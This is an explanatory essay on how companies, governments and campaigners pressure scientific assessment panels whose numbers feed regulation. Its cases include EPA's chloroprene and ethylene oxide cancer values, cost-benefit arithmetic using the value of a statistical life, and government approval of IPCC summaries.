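# Pressure on scientific assessment panels when their numbers carry regulatory consequences

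## How a panel's number comes to decide something

Governments often ask scientists for a number, such as a safe dose of a chemical or the yearly chance of a reactor accident. It usually comes from a scientific assessment panel, a group of experts whom a public body asks to judge existing evidence rather than do new research. Some of these numbers are only reported, while others determine or help determine what the law requires. Companies, campaigners, ministers and the panels' own sponsors have sometimes tried to change such numbers, the people who produce them, or how officials use them. The same could happen with artificial intelligence if a government included an expert estimate of the probability of catastrophe in its analysis of a safety rule.

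In 2010, scientists at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) judged chloroprene, which manufacturers use to make the synthetic rubber neoprene, likely to cause cancer in people. Their assessment was for the Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), the program through which EPA set toxicity values from 1985. These values express how harmful a chemical is at a given exposure. The assessment alone did not require factories to do anything. EPA (2024) later set emission standards for chloroprene after considering a risk assessment, and JD Supra reported that the cancer evaluations behind the rule came from IRIS. In the *Declaration of Christopher Meyers, P.E*, the environmental affairs manager of the Denka Performance Elastomer plant in LaPlace, Louisiana, stated that the rule required the company to install new emission controls.

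Denka Performance Elastomer had 90 days to comply. It said the equipment would take at least two years to install, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Court Won't Block Rule On La. Plant's Likely Cancer-Causing Emissions*. In an earlier court complaint, Denka put the cost of cutting its emissions from 118 tons a year to 18 between 2017 and 2020 at more than $35 million. On the day the new rule appeared in the Federal Register, the company filed its *Petition for Review* (2024), which asked a federal court to strike out the chloroprene provisions.

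### Assessing a risk and managing it

Regulators distinguish risk assessment, which means estimating how large a risk is, from risk management, which means deciding what to do about it. The standard source for the distinction is the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), which Congress requested after bitter disputes over saccharin, asbestos, formaldehyde and other substances. The committee's fourteen members were mostly academics and consultants, but they included a health official from the auto workers' union and an employee of the chemical maker American Cyanamid.

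The committee divided risk assessment into four steps. Hazard identification determines whether a chemical causes a given illness. Dose-response assessment relates the amount of exposure to the probability of the illness. Exposure assessment determines how much of the chemical people encounter, before or after controls. Risk characterization combines these findings into a description of the risk and its uncertainty. In risk management, officials then also consider engineering, cost and politics to choose a course of action.

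An IRIS value covers only two of the four steps of risk assessment, hazard identification and dose-response. A regulator can use it to judge how dangerous a given concentration of chloroprene is, but somebody still has to work out what concentration the neighbors breathe. EPA warns on its *Integrated Risk Information System* web page that the values "are not necessarily intended for use as regulatory levels". The warning is consistent with the four steps, but it is also part of a dispute about the program. EPA added it in 2026 on the instructions of a deputy administrator who thought the values too cautious.

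The 1983 distinction leaves some policy choices inside the assessment. The committee estimated that researchers had tested only about 7,000 of more than five million known substances for their ability to cause cancer. About 1,500 substances had reportedly caused cancer in animals, while fewer than 30 had a definite link to cancer in humans. An assessor therefore has to infer human risk from animals, and risk at low doses from effects at high ones, and the evidence often permits more than one inference. Choosing among them can involve policy as well as science, and the committee called such choices "risk assessment policy".

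A party that dislikes a number will therefore often find an inference to attack even when it accepts the measurements. Denka did this before the 2024 rule existed, when it asked EPA to revise the 2010 assessment, arguing that the model used to estimate human cancer risk from mouse experiments was not rigorous enough. EPA refused, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EPA rejects Denka's request to weaken assessment of chloroprene's risk to humans* (2022).

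Some reformers in the early 1980s wanted to take risk assessment away from the regulatory agencies so that policy could not distort the science. The National Research Council committee disagreed. It found no clear advantage in any one administrative structure, expected separate assessors to respond less well to an agency's timetable, and thought the basic problem was thin data, which reorganizing would not fix. It recommended a clear conceptual distinction between risk assessment and policy, independent scientific review, and written assessments that give the reasons for each choice of inference. It also wanted uniform guidelines that set the usual choices in advance. One advantage of such guidelines is that an agency doesn't have to reargue the same general question for every chemical, with a different company facing the costs each time. EPA later adopted an intermediate arrangement, keeping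 IRIS inside the agency but apart from the offices that write rules, which ProPublica reported was meant to shield the science from industry influence.

### Four links between a number and a decision

What a panel's number does depends on how law or practice ties it to a decision. Four kinds of tie cover most cases:

- Reference: an official looks the number up and is free to use it or not. Example: US states consult IRIS assessments when deciding which chemicals to deal with soonest.
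- Cost-benefit input: analysts use the number to estimate what a rule would achieve, and compare the result with what the rule would cost. Example: the illness that a tighter limit on a drinking-water contaminant would prevent.
- Regulatory cutoff: a rule sets a value in advance, and the legal duty differs according to which side of it the panel's number falls. Example: the probability of a volcanic eruption through the proposed nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain, Nevada.
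- Automatic trigger: once a number passes a set level, a duty begins with no further decision by an official. Example: air monitors at the fence of a neoprene plant that show too much chloroprene.

The order roughly reflects how much freedom officials have to set the number aside. They have a great deal when the number is a reference. They can still argue about whose estimate counts when it is a cutoff, but once they accept one, the consequence follows.

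A measured concentration sets off the chloroprene trigger, and no panel produces that number. EPA set the level at 0.3 micrograms per cubic meter of air for neoprene plants and 0.8 for others, according to Chemical Processing's *EPA's Toxic Emissions Ruling Puts Chemical Manufacturers on Notice*. The consultancy ALL4's *Final Revisions to SOCMI NESHAPs and NSPS* explains that a plant that exceeds its level has to address any emissions within its control. Expert judgment about risk can enter only through the choice of the level, so a company that wants to contest the science behind a trigger does best to do it while the agency is still writing the rule.

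In practice the categories overlap. EPA offices, state agencies and foreign governments without their own toxicologists have drawn on the same IRIS values, some as background and some as the basis for binding limits. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) described IRIS values as historically the default in cleanups under Superfund (the federal program for contaminated land), permit negotiations and similar proceedings. A default is formally only a reference, but it constrains decisions considerably more than that word suggests, because anyone who wants a different value has to produce one and defend it.

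The law also determines how much a cost-benefit estimate can influence a rule. EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation* says that a presidential order requires formal cost-benefit analysis for any rule likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more. Only one federal environmental statute, the Safe Drinking Water Act, explicitly calls for such analysis, and parts of the Clean Air Act prohibit using it as a basis for setting air quality standards. An estimate of deaths avoided, once converted to dollars, can therefore count heavily in a drinking water rule but have no legal bearing on an air quality standard.

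### What a probability is worth in money

Cost-benefit analysis compares a rule's costs with its benefits in money. For a safety rule the benefit is uncertain, because the harm might never have happened anyway, so analysts multiply by its probability:

expected benefit = probability of harm × share of the risk removed × size of the harm

Suppose, as an invented example, that a chemical tank has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 50 people, and a new valve would remove 80 percent of that risk. If analysts value each death avoided at $14.2 million, the harm from an explosion comes to $710 million. The expected benefit of the valve is then 0.001 × 0.8 × $710 million, or $568,000 a year. If the valve costs $400,000 a year, a rule requiring it passes a cost-benefit test. But if the panel instead puts the chance of an explosion at 1 in 2,000, with everything else unchanged,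 the benefit halves to $284,000 a year and the rule fails.

For rare events, experts may reasonably disagree by much more than a factor of two. If defensible estimates for the tank ranged from 1 in 500 to 1 in 10,000, the expected benefit would range from about $1.1 million to $57,000 a year. The owner and the neighbors could each cite a respectable estimate to support the answer they wanted.

The $14.2 million is a value of a statistical life, the sum a government uses to put a money value on small reductions in the risk of death, not on any particular person's life. In EPA's example, 100,000 people would each pay an average of $100 to lower their own chance of dying in the coming year by 1 in 100,000. The group could expect one fewer death and would pay $10 million in total, so the value of one statistical life is $10 million. Pollution adds a little risk to many people, whereas an explosion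 adds a great deal to a few. For pollution, EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation Estimates* (2017) describes how analysts add up the small risk reductions across the population to get a number of statistical lives saved, then multiply that number by the value of each.

Agencies use different figures. EPA's default has been $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which analysts update to the year of their study. The $14.2 million is the Department of Transportation's figure for analyses with a base year of 2025, from its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). The department's figure for 2012 was $9.1 million. From 2004, EPA's air office used a value about a tenth lower than the agency's default without having put it through scientific peer review. EPA later went back to the default.

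The value of a statistical life is also open to dispute. In a 2026 Federal Register notice, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission withdrew guidance that had doubled the value for children. The economist W. Kip Viscusi had told the commission there was "no sound rationale" for that approach. But an agency generally sets this figure in guidance that applies to many rules, while the probability of harm has to be estimated separately for each hazard, often from sparse data. A company with a single plant at stake has more to gain by disputing the probability.

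### Pressure, and when to expect it

Pressure here means any attempt by a party with a stake to change a panel's number, the panel's membership or how the number is used. The definition is deliberately neutral. It covers a company that submits a better study, a minister who removes a panel member and campaigners who demand a stricter value. Whether an attempt brought better evidence has to be judged case by case. Limiting the term to bad attempts would assume that the panel was right to begin with, and panels do make mistakes.

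A party's expected gain from contesting a number depends on its chance of moving the number, the chance that a changed number changes the decision, and how much the decision would cost it. Suppose the tank's owner, who would have to pay $400,000 a year for the valve, has a one in four chance of getting the estimate lowered far enough that it could change the decision. Contesting the estimate is worth $10,000 a year to him if officials treat it as a reference and would change their minds only one time in ten, but $100,000 a year if it decides the matter through a cutoff. This suggests the hypothesis that the more tightly a number is tied to a decision, the more reason outsiders have to contest it.

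The argument applies to both sides, though perhaps not equally. The National Research Council committee observed that those who will pay for a restriction know who they are and can quantify their losses, while the people it saves from illness can rarely be identified. However, people who know they are exposed feel strongly about it and press agencies to act before the evidence is conclusive.

The relation is probably not that simple. A loosely tied number that hundreds of officials consult may matter more to an industry than a tightly tied number that affects one plant. In February 2026 the head of the American Chemistry Council, which represents US chemical manufacturers, called for abolishing IRIS entirely, according to Bloomberg Government's *Industry Group Seeks to End Use of Certain EPA Toxicity Values* (2026). Parties also contest numbers early. Denka contested the chloroprene assessment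 at least two years before the rule that gave it force at the plant. A very tight tie can also shift pressure from the number to the law. When regulators moved to take the sweetener saccharin off the market, Congress passed special legislation to stop them, so opponents of the ban did not have to win the scientific argument.

Hazards that are expensive to control tend to attract both strict rules and determined opponents, so strict rules and strong opposition could occur together even if tying the decision to a panel's number added no pressure. The best evidence would come from a single number whose legal role changed over time while the stakes otherwise stayed about the same.

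Seven disputes allow a partial test of the hypothesis. Three concern chemicals and the people who assess them: the cancer-risk value for ethylene oxide, the assessment of formaldehyde, and the membership of US advisory committees. Two concern the probabilities of rare events, namely reactor accidents and a volcanic eruption at Yucca Mountain. The sixth concerns the US social cost of carbon, an estimate of damage in dollars. The seventh, over the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, is the hardest to explain, because their numbers bind no government and should attract the least pressure if the hypothesis is right. All seven cases involved pressure, so we cannot use them to learn how often a number closely tied to regulation goes unchallenged.

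## Government approval of IPCC summaries

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses research on climate change. It has 195 member governments, but scientists write its reports. Each round of assessment takes up to seven years and produces three main reports, on the physical science, on the impacts of warming and on mitigation (cutting emissions), followed by a synthesis. Many of the full reports exceed 1,000 pages. Each has a short Summary for Policymakers, which far more people read and which governments approve sentence by sentence.

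IPCC figures are not binding on governments, whereas US agencies have used the social cost of carbon directly in the cost-benefit analysis of rules. Governments use IPCC summaries mostly as common ground in the yearly UN climate talks, where they argue over who should cut emissions and by how much. The IPCC is also unusual in that its own rules invite governments to edit the summaries, even though they have a stake in the contents. Much of the pressure on IPCC authors is therefore official, and some of it is recorded in writing.

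### From draft to approved sentence

Governments nominate the authors, and the IPCC's Bureau, its scientific leadership, chooses among the nominees. The Bureau chose 721 people from 2,858 nominations for the sixth assessment (2015 to 2023), according to Crippa and Bayer's *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* (2026).

The authors finish the full report first, then send a draft summary to the member governments for written comments. They spend weeks or months revising the draft in response. Delegates and authors then meet for several days, and sometimes nights, to go through the revised text one sentence at a time. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) describes this last stage, the plenary. Delegates raise objections, the authors explain the science, and the scientists chairing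 the session propose new wording on the spot. Each sentence must pass by consensus, so one determined delegation can hold it up for hours.

Governments "accept" the long chapters as a comprehensive, objective and balanced account without discussing individual lines, according to an IPCC (2024) factsheet on approval. Apart from small editorial corrections, the authors may then change a chapter only to make it consistent with the approved summary, and they must list those changes in writing. In principle, a political compromise in the summary could enter the chapters this way. The main obstacle is that the summary must itself agree with the chapters, and the authors are present during approval to say when a proposed sentence does not.

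The requirement that a summary be consistent with the underlying chapters is better at stopping false statements than omissions. A delegation needs the authors' agreement to insert a sentence the chapters contradict, but it can get a true sentence removed just by continuing to object, because the shorter summary is still consistent with the chapters. Governments with a weak scientific case are therefore likely to do better by cutting and qualifying than by inserting their own claims.

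### How the text changes

Mach and colleagues compared the draft that governments received with the published version for all eight summaries of the fourth assessment (2007) and the fifth (2013 to 2014). Every summary grew, by between 17 percent (the 2007 summary on impacts) and 53 percent (the 2007 summary on mitigation). In the fifth assessment, the average length rose from 8,309 words to 10,518, not counting figures and tables.

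For the 2014 summary on impacts, the researchers assigned each of the 886 revisions up to two purposes. The authors made 598 of the revisions before the plenary, and the other 288 came during it. The table shows the main purposes as a share of all purposes assigned at each stage.

| Purpose | Before the plenary | During the plenary |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 20% | 13% |
| Scientific rigor | 18% | 10% |
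| Explanation | 12% | 14% |
| More complete examples and concepts | 8% | 15% |
| Relevance to policy | 6% | 15% |
| Emphasis and balance | 12% | 17% |

The plenary produced about a third of the revisions but nearly half of the added length. Much of the text it added was explanation or examples that delegates wanted. Delegates approved three long tables of examples fairly quickly, possibly because the authors could add a case for a government without changing a general finding.

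These figures suggest that approval is mostly ordinary editing. But Christopher Field, one of the four researchers who compiled them, had co-chaired the working group that wrote the 2014 impacts summary, and he called the approval process "a little jewel" in Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* The team picked that summary because they knew it best, which let them explain why a phrase had changed but also meant that they were partly judging their own work. Neither the word counts nor the list of purposes shows whose interests a change served. For example, a qualification that makes a sentence longer may also make it weaker.

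Deletions are more informative. In six of the eight summaries, the revisions removed at most 17 words for every 100 they added. The figure was 47 for the 2007 summary on impacts and 33 for the 2014 summary on mitigation, both of which had unusually tense plenaries. Mach and colleagues were unsure whether political conflict had led to the cuts or the authors had rewritten their drafts so heavily beforehand that delegates arrived annoyed, but they accepted that cuts on this scale could politicize or distort a summary.

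### Whose written comments succeed

If the 2014 impacts summary is typical, most of the revising happens before delegates meet, when the authors still control the text. The political scientists Lorenzo Crippa and Patrick Bayer studied that stage for the sixth assessment's mitigation summary, published in 2022. They collected all 4,954 government comments on the draft and excluded those that dealt with several passages, made several points, came from the European Union or only corrected the language, which left 3,646.

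Research assistants then compared the drafts from before and after the authors' revision. They counted a comment as incorporated if the authors had changed the text at all to meet its point, in wording or in spirit. By this generous standard, the authors incorporated 31 percent of the comments, or more than 1,000 on a draft of about 40 pages, and 8 percent of the comments led to a deletion.

The share of government comments that authors accept doesn't by itself measure distortion, because some of the requested changes clearly improved the text. The United States asked why onshore wind had twice the electricity market share of solar panels when the two had about the same capacity worldwide, and the authors rewrote a caption to explain that wind turbines produce about twice as much electricity from the same capacity. They also deleted the word "potential" from one paragraph at India's request.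 They rejected Argentina's request to replace "plant-based diets" with "low carbon options", and Saudi Arabia's complaint that a projection of warming under current policies was "policy prescriptive".

Crippa and Bayer looked instead at which government made each comment. Each paragraph of the summary cites the chapters behind it, so they could identify which authors were responsible for answering a comment and where those authors worked, regardless of citizenship. Using a statistical model, they compared a government's success in getting comments accepted on passages where many of the responsible authors worked in its country with its success on passages where few did. The model also allows for some passages attracting more acceptable comments than others.

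Authors were more receptive to comments from the governments of the countries they worked in. The predicted chance of acceptance was 0.43 when the team included no academics working in the commenting country, and 0.63 when they made up about a third of the team. Both figures are model predictions and differ from the raw acceptance rate of 31 percent, so the 20-point difference between them matters more than their level. A third is also an unusually large share, since even the United States, which had more authors than any other country, supplied only about a tenth of the total. In a more ordinary case, a paragraph on energy demand, British academics were 12 percent of the team, which raised the chance of acceptance for a British comment by about 0.09. For deletions, the predicted chance doubled from 0.04 to 0.08, but that estimate is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

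Crippa and Bayer think career incentives explain the pattern better than orders from governments do. Governments appoint people to scientific commissions, nominate them for international posts, and decide which fields get research money. An academic who takes up a home government's comment may therefore help his own career without anyone pressuring him. To check their assumptions, the two researchers invited 1,201 IPCC authors from the fifth and sixth assessments to take a survey, and 225 replied. Sixty percent said they had become authors partly for visibility as a leading researcher, and about a quarter mentioned future academic or political appointments. Two thirds thought that IPCC reports influence national research priorities. Almost half had faced a conflict between the report's integrity and promoting their own research, or had heard other authors describe one. Only 10 percent regarded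 the summaries as purely scientific documents.

The survey also included an experiment, which did not find that authors favored comments from their own governments. Authors read six invented draft statements, each with an invented government comment, and the researchers randomly varied whether the comment appeared to come from the author's own country. Home-country comments did about five percentage points worse than others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The main analysis included 167 authors, but detecting an effect of that size would have taken about 400. Crippa and Bayer suggest that the experiment left little room for favoritism because respondents decided alone and on the record, whereas authors working on an actual report decide as part of a team and can point to its thousand pages for justification. This explanation is plausible, but they acknowledge that they arrived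 at it after seeing the results.

Their argument against direct pressure is weaker than their evidence for the pattern itself. They reason that governments could most easily give orders to their own employees, yet they found no clear favoritism among authors who worked outside universities and research institutes. In their main model, however, the estimated effect for this group is as large per percentage point as the effect for researchers in general, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. One author who answered the survey wrote that colleagues "might fear retaliation", which sounds more like pressure than ambition.

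Another, more innocent explanation is that a country strong in battery research, for example, may supply both the scientists who wrote the passage on batteries and the best-informed comments on it. The model corrects for a country's general scientific strength but not for its strength in one subject, and controls for a comment's length, readability and technical vocabulary would only partly capture its quality. Still, the finding is worth taking seriously because the usual safeguards don't address it. Governments cannot choose which of their nominees become authors, and Crippa and Bayer found no sign that governments aim their comments at passages their own scientists wrote. Countries with many scientists may gain an advantage anyway. Five countries (the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and India) supplied 97 of the authors, roughly four in ten.

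### The carbon budget and the missing figures

Delegates in the plenary argue in front of one another, close to the deadline. Two disputes from the fifth assessment ended in opposite ways.

The first, in September 2013, was over the carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide that people can emit while keeping warming below a given limit. The idea rests on a lucky cancellation in the physics, which Lahn (2020), in *Changing climate change*, sets out. As carbon dioxide builds up, each extra ton traps less additional heat. But the ocean also absorbs a smaller share of each ton, so more of it stays in the air. The two effects roughly offset each other, and warming rises almost in a straight line with all the carbon dioxide emitted so far:

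warming from carbon dioxide ≈ constant × total emissions to date

If each trillion tons of carbon dioxide added half a degree Celsius, to take a round figure, a limit of two degrees would allow four trillion tons over all of history. Countries would have to share what was left after subtracting past emissions. Earlier reports had focused on the level at which to stabilize the concentration of greenhouse gases, which left room for emissions to continue at a low rate. With a budget, carbon dioxide emissions eventually have to fall to about zero, and much of the world's coal, oil and gas has to stay in the ground.

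China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil were among the countries that opposed the passage on cumulative emissions, which was the last part of the physical science summary to be approved, according to accounts of the meeting. One complaint was that a figure showing the straight-line relationship between cumulative emissions and warming ignored greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide. The complaint was convenient for opponents of the passage, but it was also scientifically fair, since other gases do add to warming.

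Review comments and rumors had led the authors to expect trouble, so they had backed each sentence of the relevant chapter with many references. During the meeting they stayed in touch with colleagues elsewhere who could compile model results whenever a delegate asked for more. The argument lasted into the early hours of the final day, with a press conference already scheduled. The objecting countries eventually gave in, though they did get some additions. Mach and colleagues found that the findings on cumulative emissions grew from 145 words in the draft to 275 in the published summary.

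Some of the researchers behind the carbon budget had policy aims of their own. They said in their papers that they wanted to change how governments set climate targets, and several of them then contributed to the IPCC chapter. A year later, pressure from the opposite side led to the inclusion of less well-supported figures. Developing countries that wanted a limit stricter than two degrees asked for 1.5-degree budgets in a table for the synthesis report. Hardly any published studies had calculated them, so the scientists derived figures from model runs designed for higher temperatures. Lahn, who interviewed the scientists, reports that they included the figures because they feared some of those countries would otherwise oppose the whole table. The table then passed without controversy, including a row that compared the budgets with the much larger stock of fossil fuels still available. The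 scientists had expected a fight over that row and wondered whether the Saudi delegation had been paying attention.

By contrast, the 2014 summary on mitigation lost material. Its draft contained figures that sorted countries' greenhouse gas emissions by region or income group. Mach and colleagues confirm that three figures, with ten panels in total, were removed during review and approval. The section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233. Governments were then negotiating what became the Paris Agreement of 2015, and a chart of emissions by income group bears directly on which countries ought to cut emissions. The synthesis report later that year also lost a box on "dangerous" climate change, the term the 1992 UN climate treaty uses to define its goal. A similar box in the impacts summary survived and grew by a third after long discussion, so the subject alone did not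 determine the outcome. Mach and colleagues partly attribute the outcome to how the chairs run a session.

The science in the chapters was reasonably secure in both disputes. Objectors to the carbon budget asked the IPCC to leave out a new result that the authors considered central and had prepared to defend line by line. The emissions charts used familiar data, and the dispute was over the choice of categories. No published study can establish that income group is the right way to sort countries, so the authors had less support for their choice. That this difference mattered is a conjecture from two cases, and the strained mood of the 2014 session may have mattered as much.

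More recent reports suggest that delegations also get outright distortions approved. Inside Climate News' *Corporate Interests ‘Watered Down’ the Latest IPCC Climate Report, Investigations Find* collected news accounts of the plenary on the 2023 synthesis report. According to those accounts, countries that produce fossil fuels and meat weakened or removed references to the environmental damage from both, and in many cases the resulting text contradicted the evidence. If so, the rule that a summary must agree with its chapters failed. But journalists' accounts of a closed meeting are weaker evidence than a comparison of drafts, and a softened sentence is much easier to reconcile with the rule than one that contradicts a chapter.

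### When the next reports appear

Since 2024, governments have fought more over when the next reports will come out than over what they will say. The seventh assessment began in July 2023. At a meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026, governments failed for the sixth time to agree on dates for its three main reports. In earlier rounds, they agreed on the dates in less than two years, according to Carbon Brief's April 2026 *Q&A* on the dispute.

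The dates matter because of the global stocktake, a review every five years of the world's progress under the Paris Agreement. Countries have pledged to consider the "best available science" in it, and its results inform their next national targets. The second stocktake ends in November 2028. The Addis Ababa meeting narrowed the choice to four timetables (Bomzan 2026, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*). All four place the physical science report in April or May 2028. Two would also have the mitigation report ready in time, in September or October, while the other two would delay it until February or July 2029, after the stocktake ends.

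Dozens of countries want all three reports in 2028. The island state of Vanuatu argued that a delay would leave governments without important information before major meetings, and the Netherlands said that later reports would be much less relevant to policy. Bill Hare, head of the research group Climate Analytics, told Carbon Brief that during the first stocktake IPCC authors could challenge countries' weak arguments in person. If the reports come late, he expects "so-called science" from other sources to fill the gap. After the Addis Ababa meeting, France's climate envoy, Benoît Faraco, warned of "costly lost time", according to The Brussels Times' *UN fails to agree on climate science report* (2026).

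India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have been the most vocal supporters of a slower schedule. They argue mainly that haste excludes poorer countries. Review periods for the different reports would overlap, and a government with a handful of climate specialists cannot read several very long drafts at once. An early cutoff for new literature would also hurt researchers in developing countries, who find it harder to publish in academic journals. Patricia Nying'uro, who represents Kenya at the IPCC, said the timetable left developing countries too little time to do research, publish it and have "meaningful input". Saudi Arabia added that the IPCC has a broader job than supplying the stocktake, and that it would be improper to compress its work to meet external deadlines.

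Supporters of the 2028 date reply that the overlap is deliberate, because it lets experts see two drafts side by side, and that IPCC rules call for coordinating its meetings with related international ones where possible. They also deny that the schedule is rushed. Luxembourg said the fair comparison was with the fifth assessment, since the pandemic had delayed the sixth. That doesn't help its case much, because a mitigation report in September 2028 would come five years and two months after the start of the round, compared with six years in the fifth assessment. This is close to the fourth, which took five years and one month. Bomzan, writing for the Third World Network, a group critical of the faster schedule, counts from August 2025, when the IPCC selected the authors, which would give them less than three years before the technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028.

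The objection about inclusion has substance, but the governments that make it include large producers of oil, gas and coal. Yao Zhe of Greenpeace East Asia told Carbon Brief that the countries opposing the 2028 timetable resemble those that have slowed or blocked talks on cutting emissions. Kari De Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva, thinks that "clearly, there is obstruction" but that some of the comments on inclusion are legitimate. Poorer countries don't all take the same side. Vanuatu is a developing country, and Hare counts many of the least developed countries and small island states among those who want the earlier date.

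The dispute then spread to the budget. Some governments objected to budget proposals that seemed to favor one timetable, and without an agreed budget for 2027 the IPCC's staff could not have spent the funds they already had. Carbon Brief's December 2026 *Q&A* reports that governments agreed on a partial 2027 budget at a three-day online meeting early that month, and again put off the decision on the timetable. Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, called the result a "severe compromise". The meeting also illustrated the inclusion argument. More than 30 African countries had warned beforehand that unreliable electricity and internet connections would make it hard to attend, and a negotiator from Chad said that fewer than ten African countries managed to take part.

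Delay is a form of pressure that the approval rules do little to prevent. A government can object without disputing any finding, so authors can't answer it with references and model runs. Skea said in April that drafting had not slowed down, but objectors can still affect whether the approved text is ready when other governments want to use it. This suggests that a number can attract pressure because of how governments expect to use it, even when it has no legal force. The stocktake does not bind anyone to an IPCC figure, but Matti Goldberg, a former official at the UN climate secretariat, expects that publishing in 2028 would put countries under much more pressure to show ambition.

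### What governments get from approving the text

Defenders of approval usually argue that it makes governments own the findings. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told heads of government in 2009 that because their own governments had approved the report, they had "full ownership of its contents". Field and his colleague Vicente Barros later called this shared ownership a key contribution to the IPCC's influence. De Pryck (2022), in *Governmental Approval*, quotes both statements but adds that governments can also use approval to make a report less relevant to policy.

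The history of the carbon budget supports the defense of government approval. When scientists presented the idea to climate negotiators in 2009, the negotiators said it would have to go through the IPCC before policymakers could seriously consider it. The underlying papers had just appeared in *Nature*, so the negotiators were not asking for better peer review. The idea went through the IPCC in 2013 and 2014, and in 2015 the Paris Agreement adopted a goal of balancing emissions and removals in the second half of the century. Other forces were also pushing toward that goal, and there is no comparable climate panel without government approval to show what would have happened otherwise. The timing dispute is also indirect evidence for the defense, because a government that could easily disown an approved summary would have little reason to argue for nearly three years over its publication date.

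Ownership of a summary does not necessarily extend beyond the delegation that approved it. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas emissions* (2025) tested whether one message from the summaries had reached British lawmakers, and found that they underestimated how soon emissions have to peak. Britain had sent 381 comments on the draft of the 2022 mitigation summary, more than any country except the United States and France, so its officials had clearly read the text closely. But their approval could not ensure that members of Parliament would know what was in it.

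The defense is also weakest where the stakes between countries are highest. Governments commit only to the sentences they approve, and anything they cannot agree on stays in chapters that few policymakers read. The 2014 emissions charts would probably have been more useful to negotiators than many of the examples that delegates added elsewhere. A panel that gave governments no say over its text could have published those charts in its summary, but governments that disliked them could then have said they had never agreed to them. The newer panels on AI could choose this approach.

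## The disputed cancer-risk value for ethylene oxide

Ethylene oxide is a colorless gas that kills microorganisms on products that heat or moisture would damage. US companies use it to sterilize heart valves, syringes, catheters and other medical devices, about 20 billion a year, or half the national total (EPA, 2026). Chemical plants also turn it into antifreeze, plastics and adhesives. But the gas causes cancer in people, and sterilization plants and chemical plants both release some of it into the air nearby residents breathe.

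EPA's estimate of how strongly ethylene oxide causes cancer helps determine which pollution controls a factory must install. EPA raised that estimate sharply in 2016. In 2020, the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality adopted an estimate thousands of times lower, based on the same study of workers. Plants in Texas release nearly half of all the ethylene oxide emitted in the United States, so the state's industry has a large stake in which estimate regulators use.

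### From exposed workers to a unit risk

The number in dispute is a unit risk estimate, the added lifetime chance of cancer per unit of a chemical in the air breathed. A convenient unit here is one part per billion (ppb), or one molecule of the gas in every billion molecules of air. A regulator uses the estimate by multiplying:

added lifetime risk = unit risk × average concentration breathed over a lifetime

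Nobody could detect one extra cancer per 100,000 people living near a plant among the many cancers that occur anyway, so assessors start with data on workers who breathed far more of the gas. EPA and Texas both relied on a study by the federal National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) that followed 18,235 men and women who worked at sterilization plants.

The study measures exposure in ppm-years, the concentration in parts per million multiplied by the years a person worked. The median worker had 5.6 ppm-years, and the average was 27 because some workers had very high exposures. Someone who breathed 0.001 ppb for 70 years would accumulate only 0.00007 ppm-years, about 1/80,000 of the median worker's exposure, ignoring the difference between a work shift and a full day. The unit risk therefore depends heavily on how assessors extrapolate from the workers' exposures to the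 neighbors' much lower ones.

NIOSH had few direct measurements of the workers' exposures from before 1978, so its researchers estimated earlier levels from plant records, such as the volume of the sterilizers. Companies argued that the true levels had been much higher, which would mean that it took more of the gas to cause the same cancers and that the gas was less potent than it appeared. EPA's Science Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts, found some of the estimated levels surprising but judged the NIOSH data the most appropriate to use. Judge Garcia recounts this history in *Huntsman Petrochemical LLC v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), the appeals court ruling on EPA's value. The assessment took eighteen years, from 1998 to 2016, and went through repeated public comment and review by the board.

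### Two lines through the same data

In the NIOSH data, the risk of lymphoid cancers (cancers of certain white blood cells) rose quickly at fairly low exposures and then leveled off. EPA fitted two connected straight segments, steep at low exposures and shallow at high exposures. Texas used a log-linear model, which over this range amounts to a single straight line with a shallow slope.

An invented example shows how much this choice can matter. Suppose workers with 5 units of exposure have 1.5 times the normal cancer risk, and workers with 100 units have 1.8 times. A two-piece line rises by 0.1 per unit up to 5 units, then by about 0.003 per unit. A single line from no exposure to 100 units rises by 0.008 per unit. Both lines give the same risk at 100 units, but at the low exposures that matter to neighbors, the two-piece line gives an added risk about twelve times as high.

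EPA chose its model by two statistical measures of fit and by plotting the candidates to see which best followed averages of the data at low exposures. Texas also weighed the biology. Ethylene oxide damages DNA directly, and for such chemicals the state's guidelines normally call for a straight line from the observed data down to zero.

The two assessments differ in what they counted as well as in the shape of the line. EPA counted both lymphoid and breast cancers, while Texas left out breast cancer because it judged the evidence insufficient. Texas also modeled deaths from lymphoid cancer rather than cases, which include people who survive.

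### How far apart the values are

The Texas agency's unit risk was 2.5 in a million per ppb before an adjustment for childhood, according to the National Academies' *Review of Texas Commission on Environmental Quality's Ethylene Oxide Development Support Document* (2025). On that figure, a concentration of 4 ppb would give an added risk of 1 in 100,000. Texas then adopted EPA's standard adjustment, which treats a DNA-damaging chemical as ten times as potent before age 2 and three times as potent from 2 to 16. Averaged over 70 years, this raises the risk by a factor of about 1.66:

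2.5 in a million × 1.66 ≈ 4.1 in a million per ppb

10 in a million ÷ 4.1 in a million per ppb ≈ 2.4 ppb

The result matches the long-term level of 2.4 ppb that Texas uses to set limits for proposed air permits, up from a preliminary 1 ppb, according to ECOS's *Texas Adjusts Exposure Limit for Medical Equipment Sterilizer Ethylene Oxide*.

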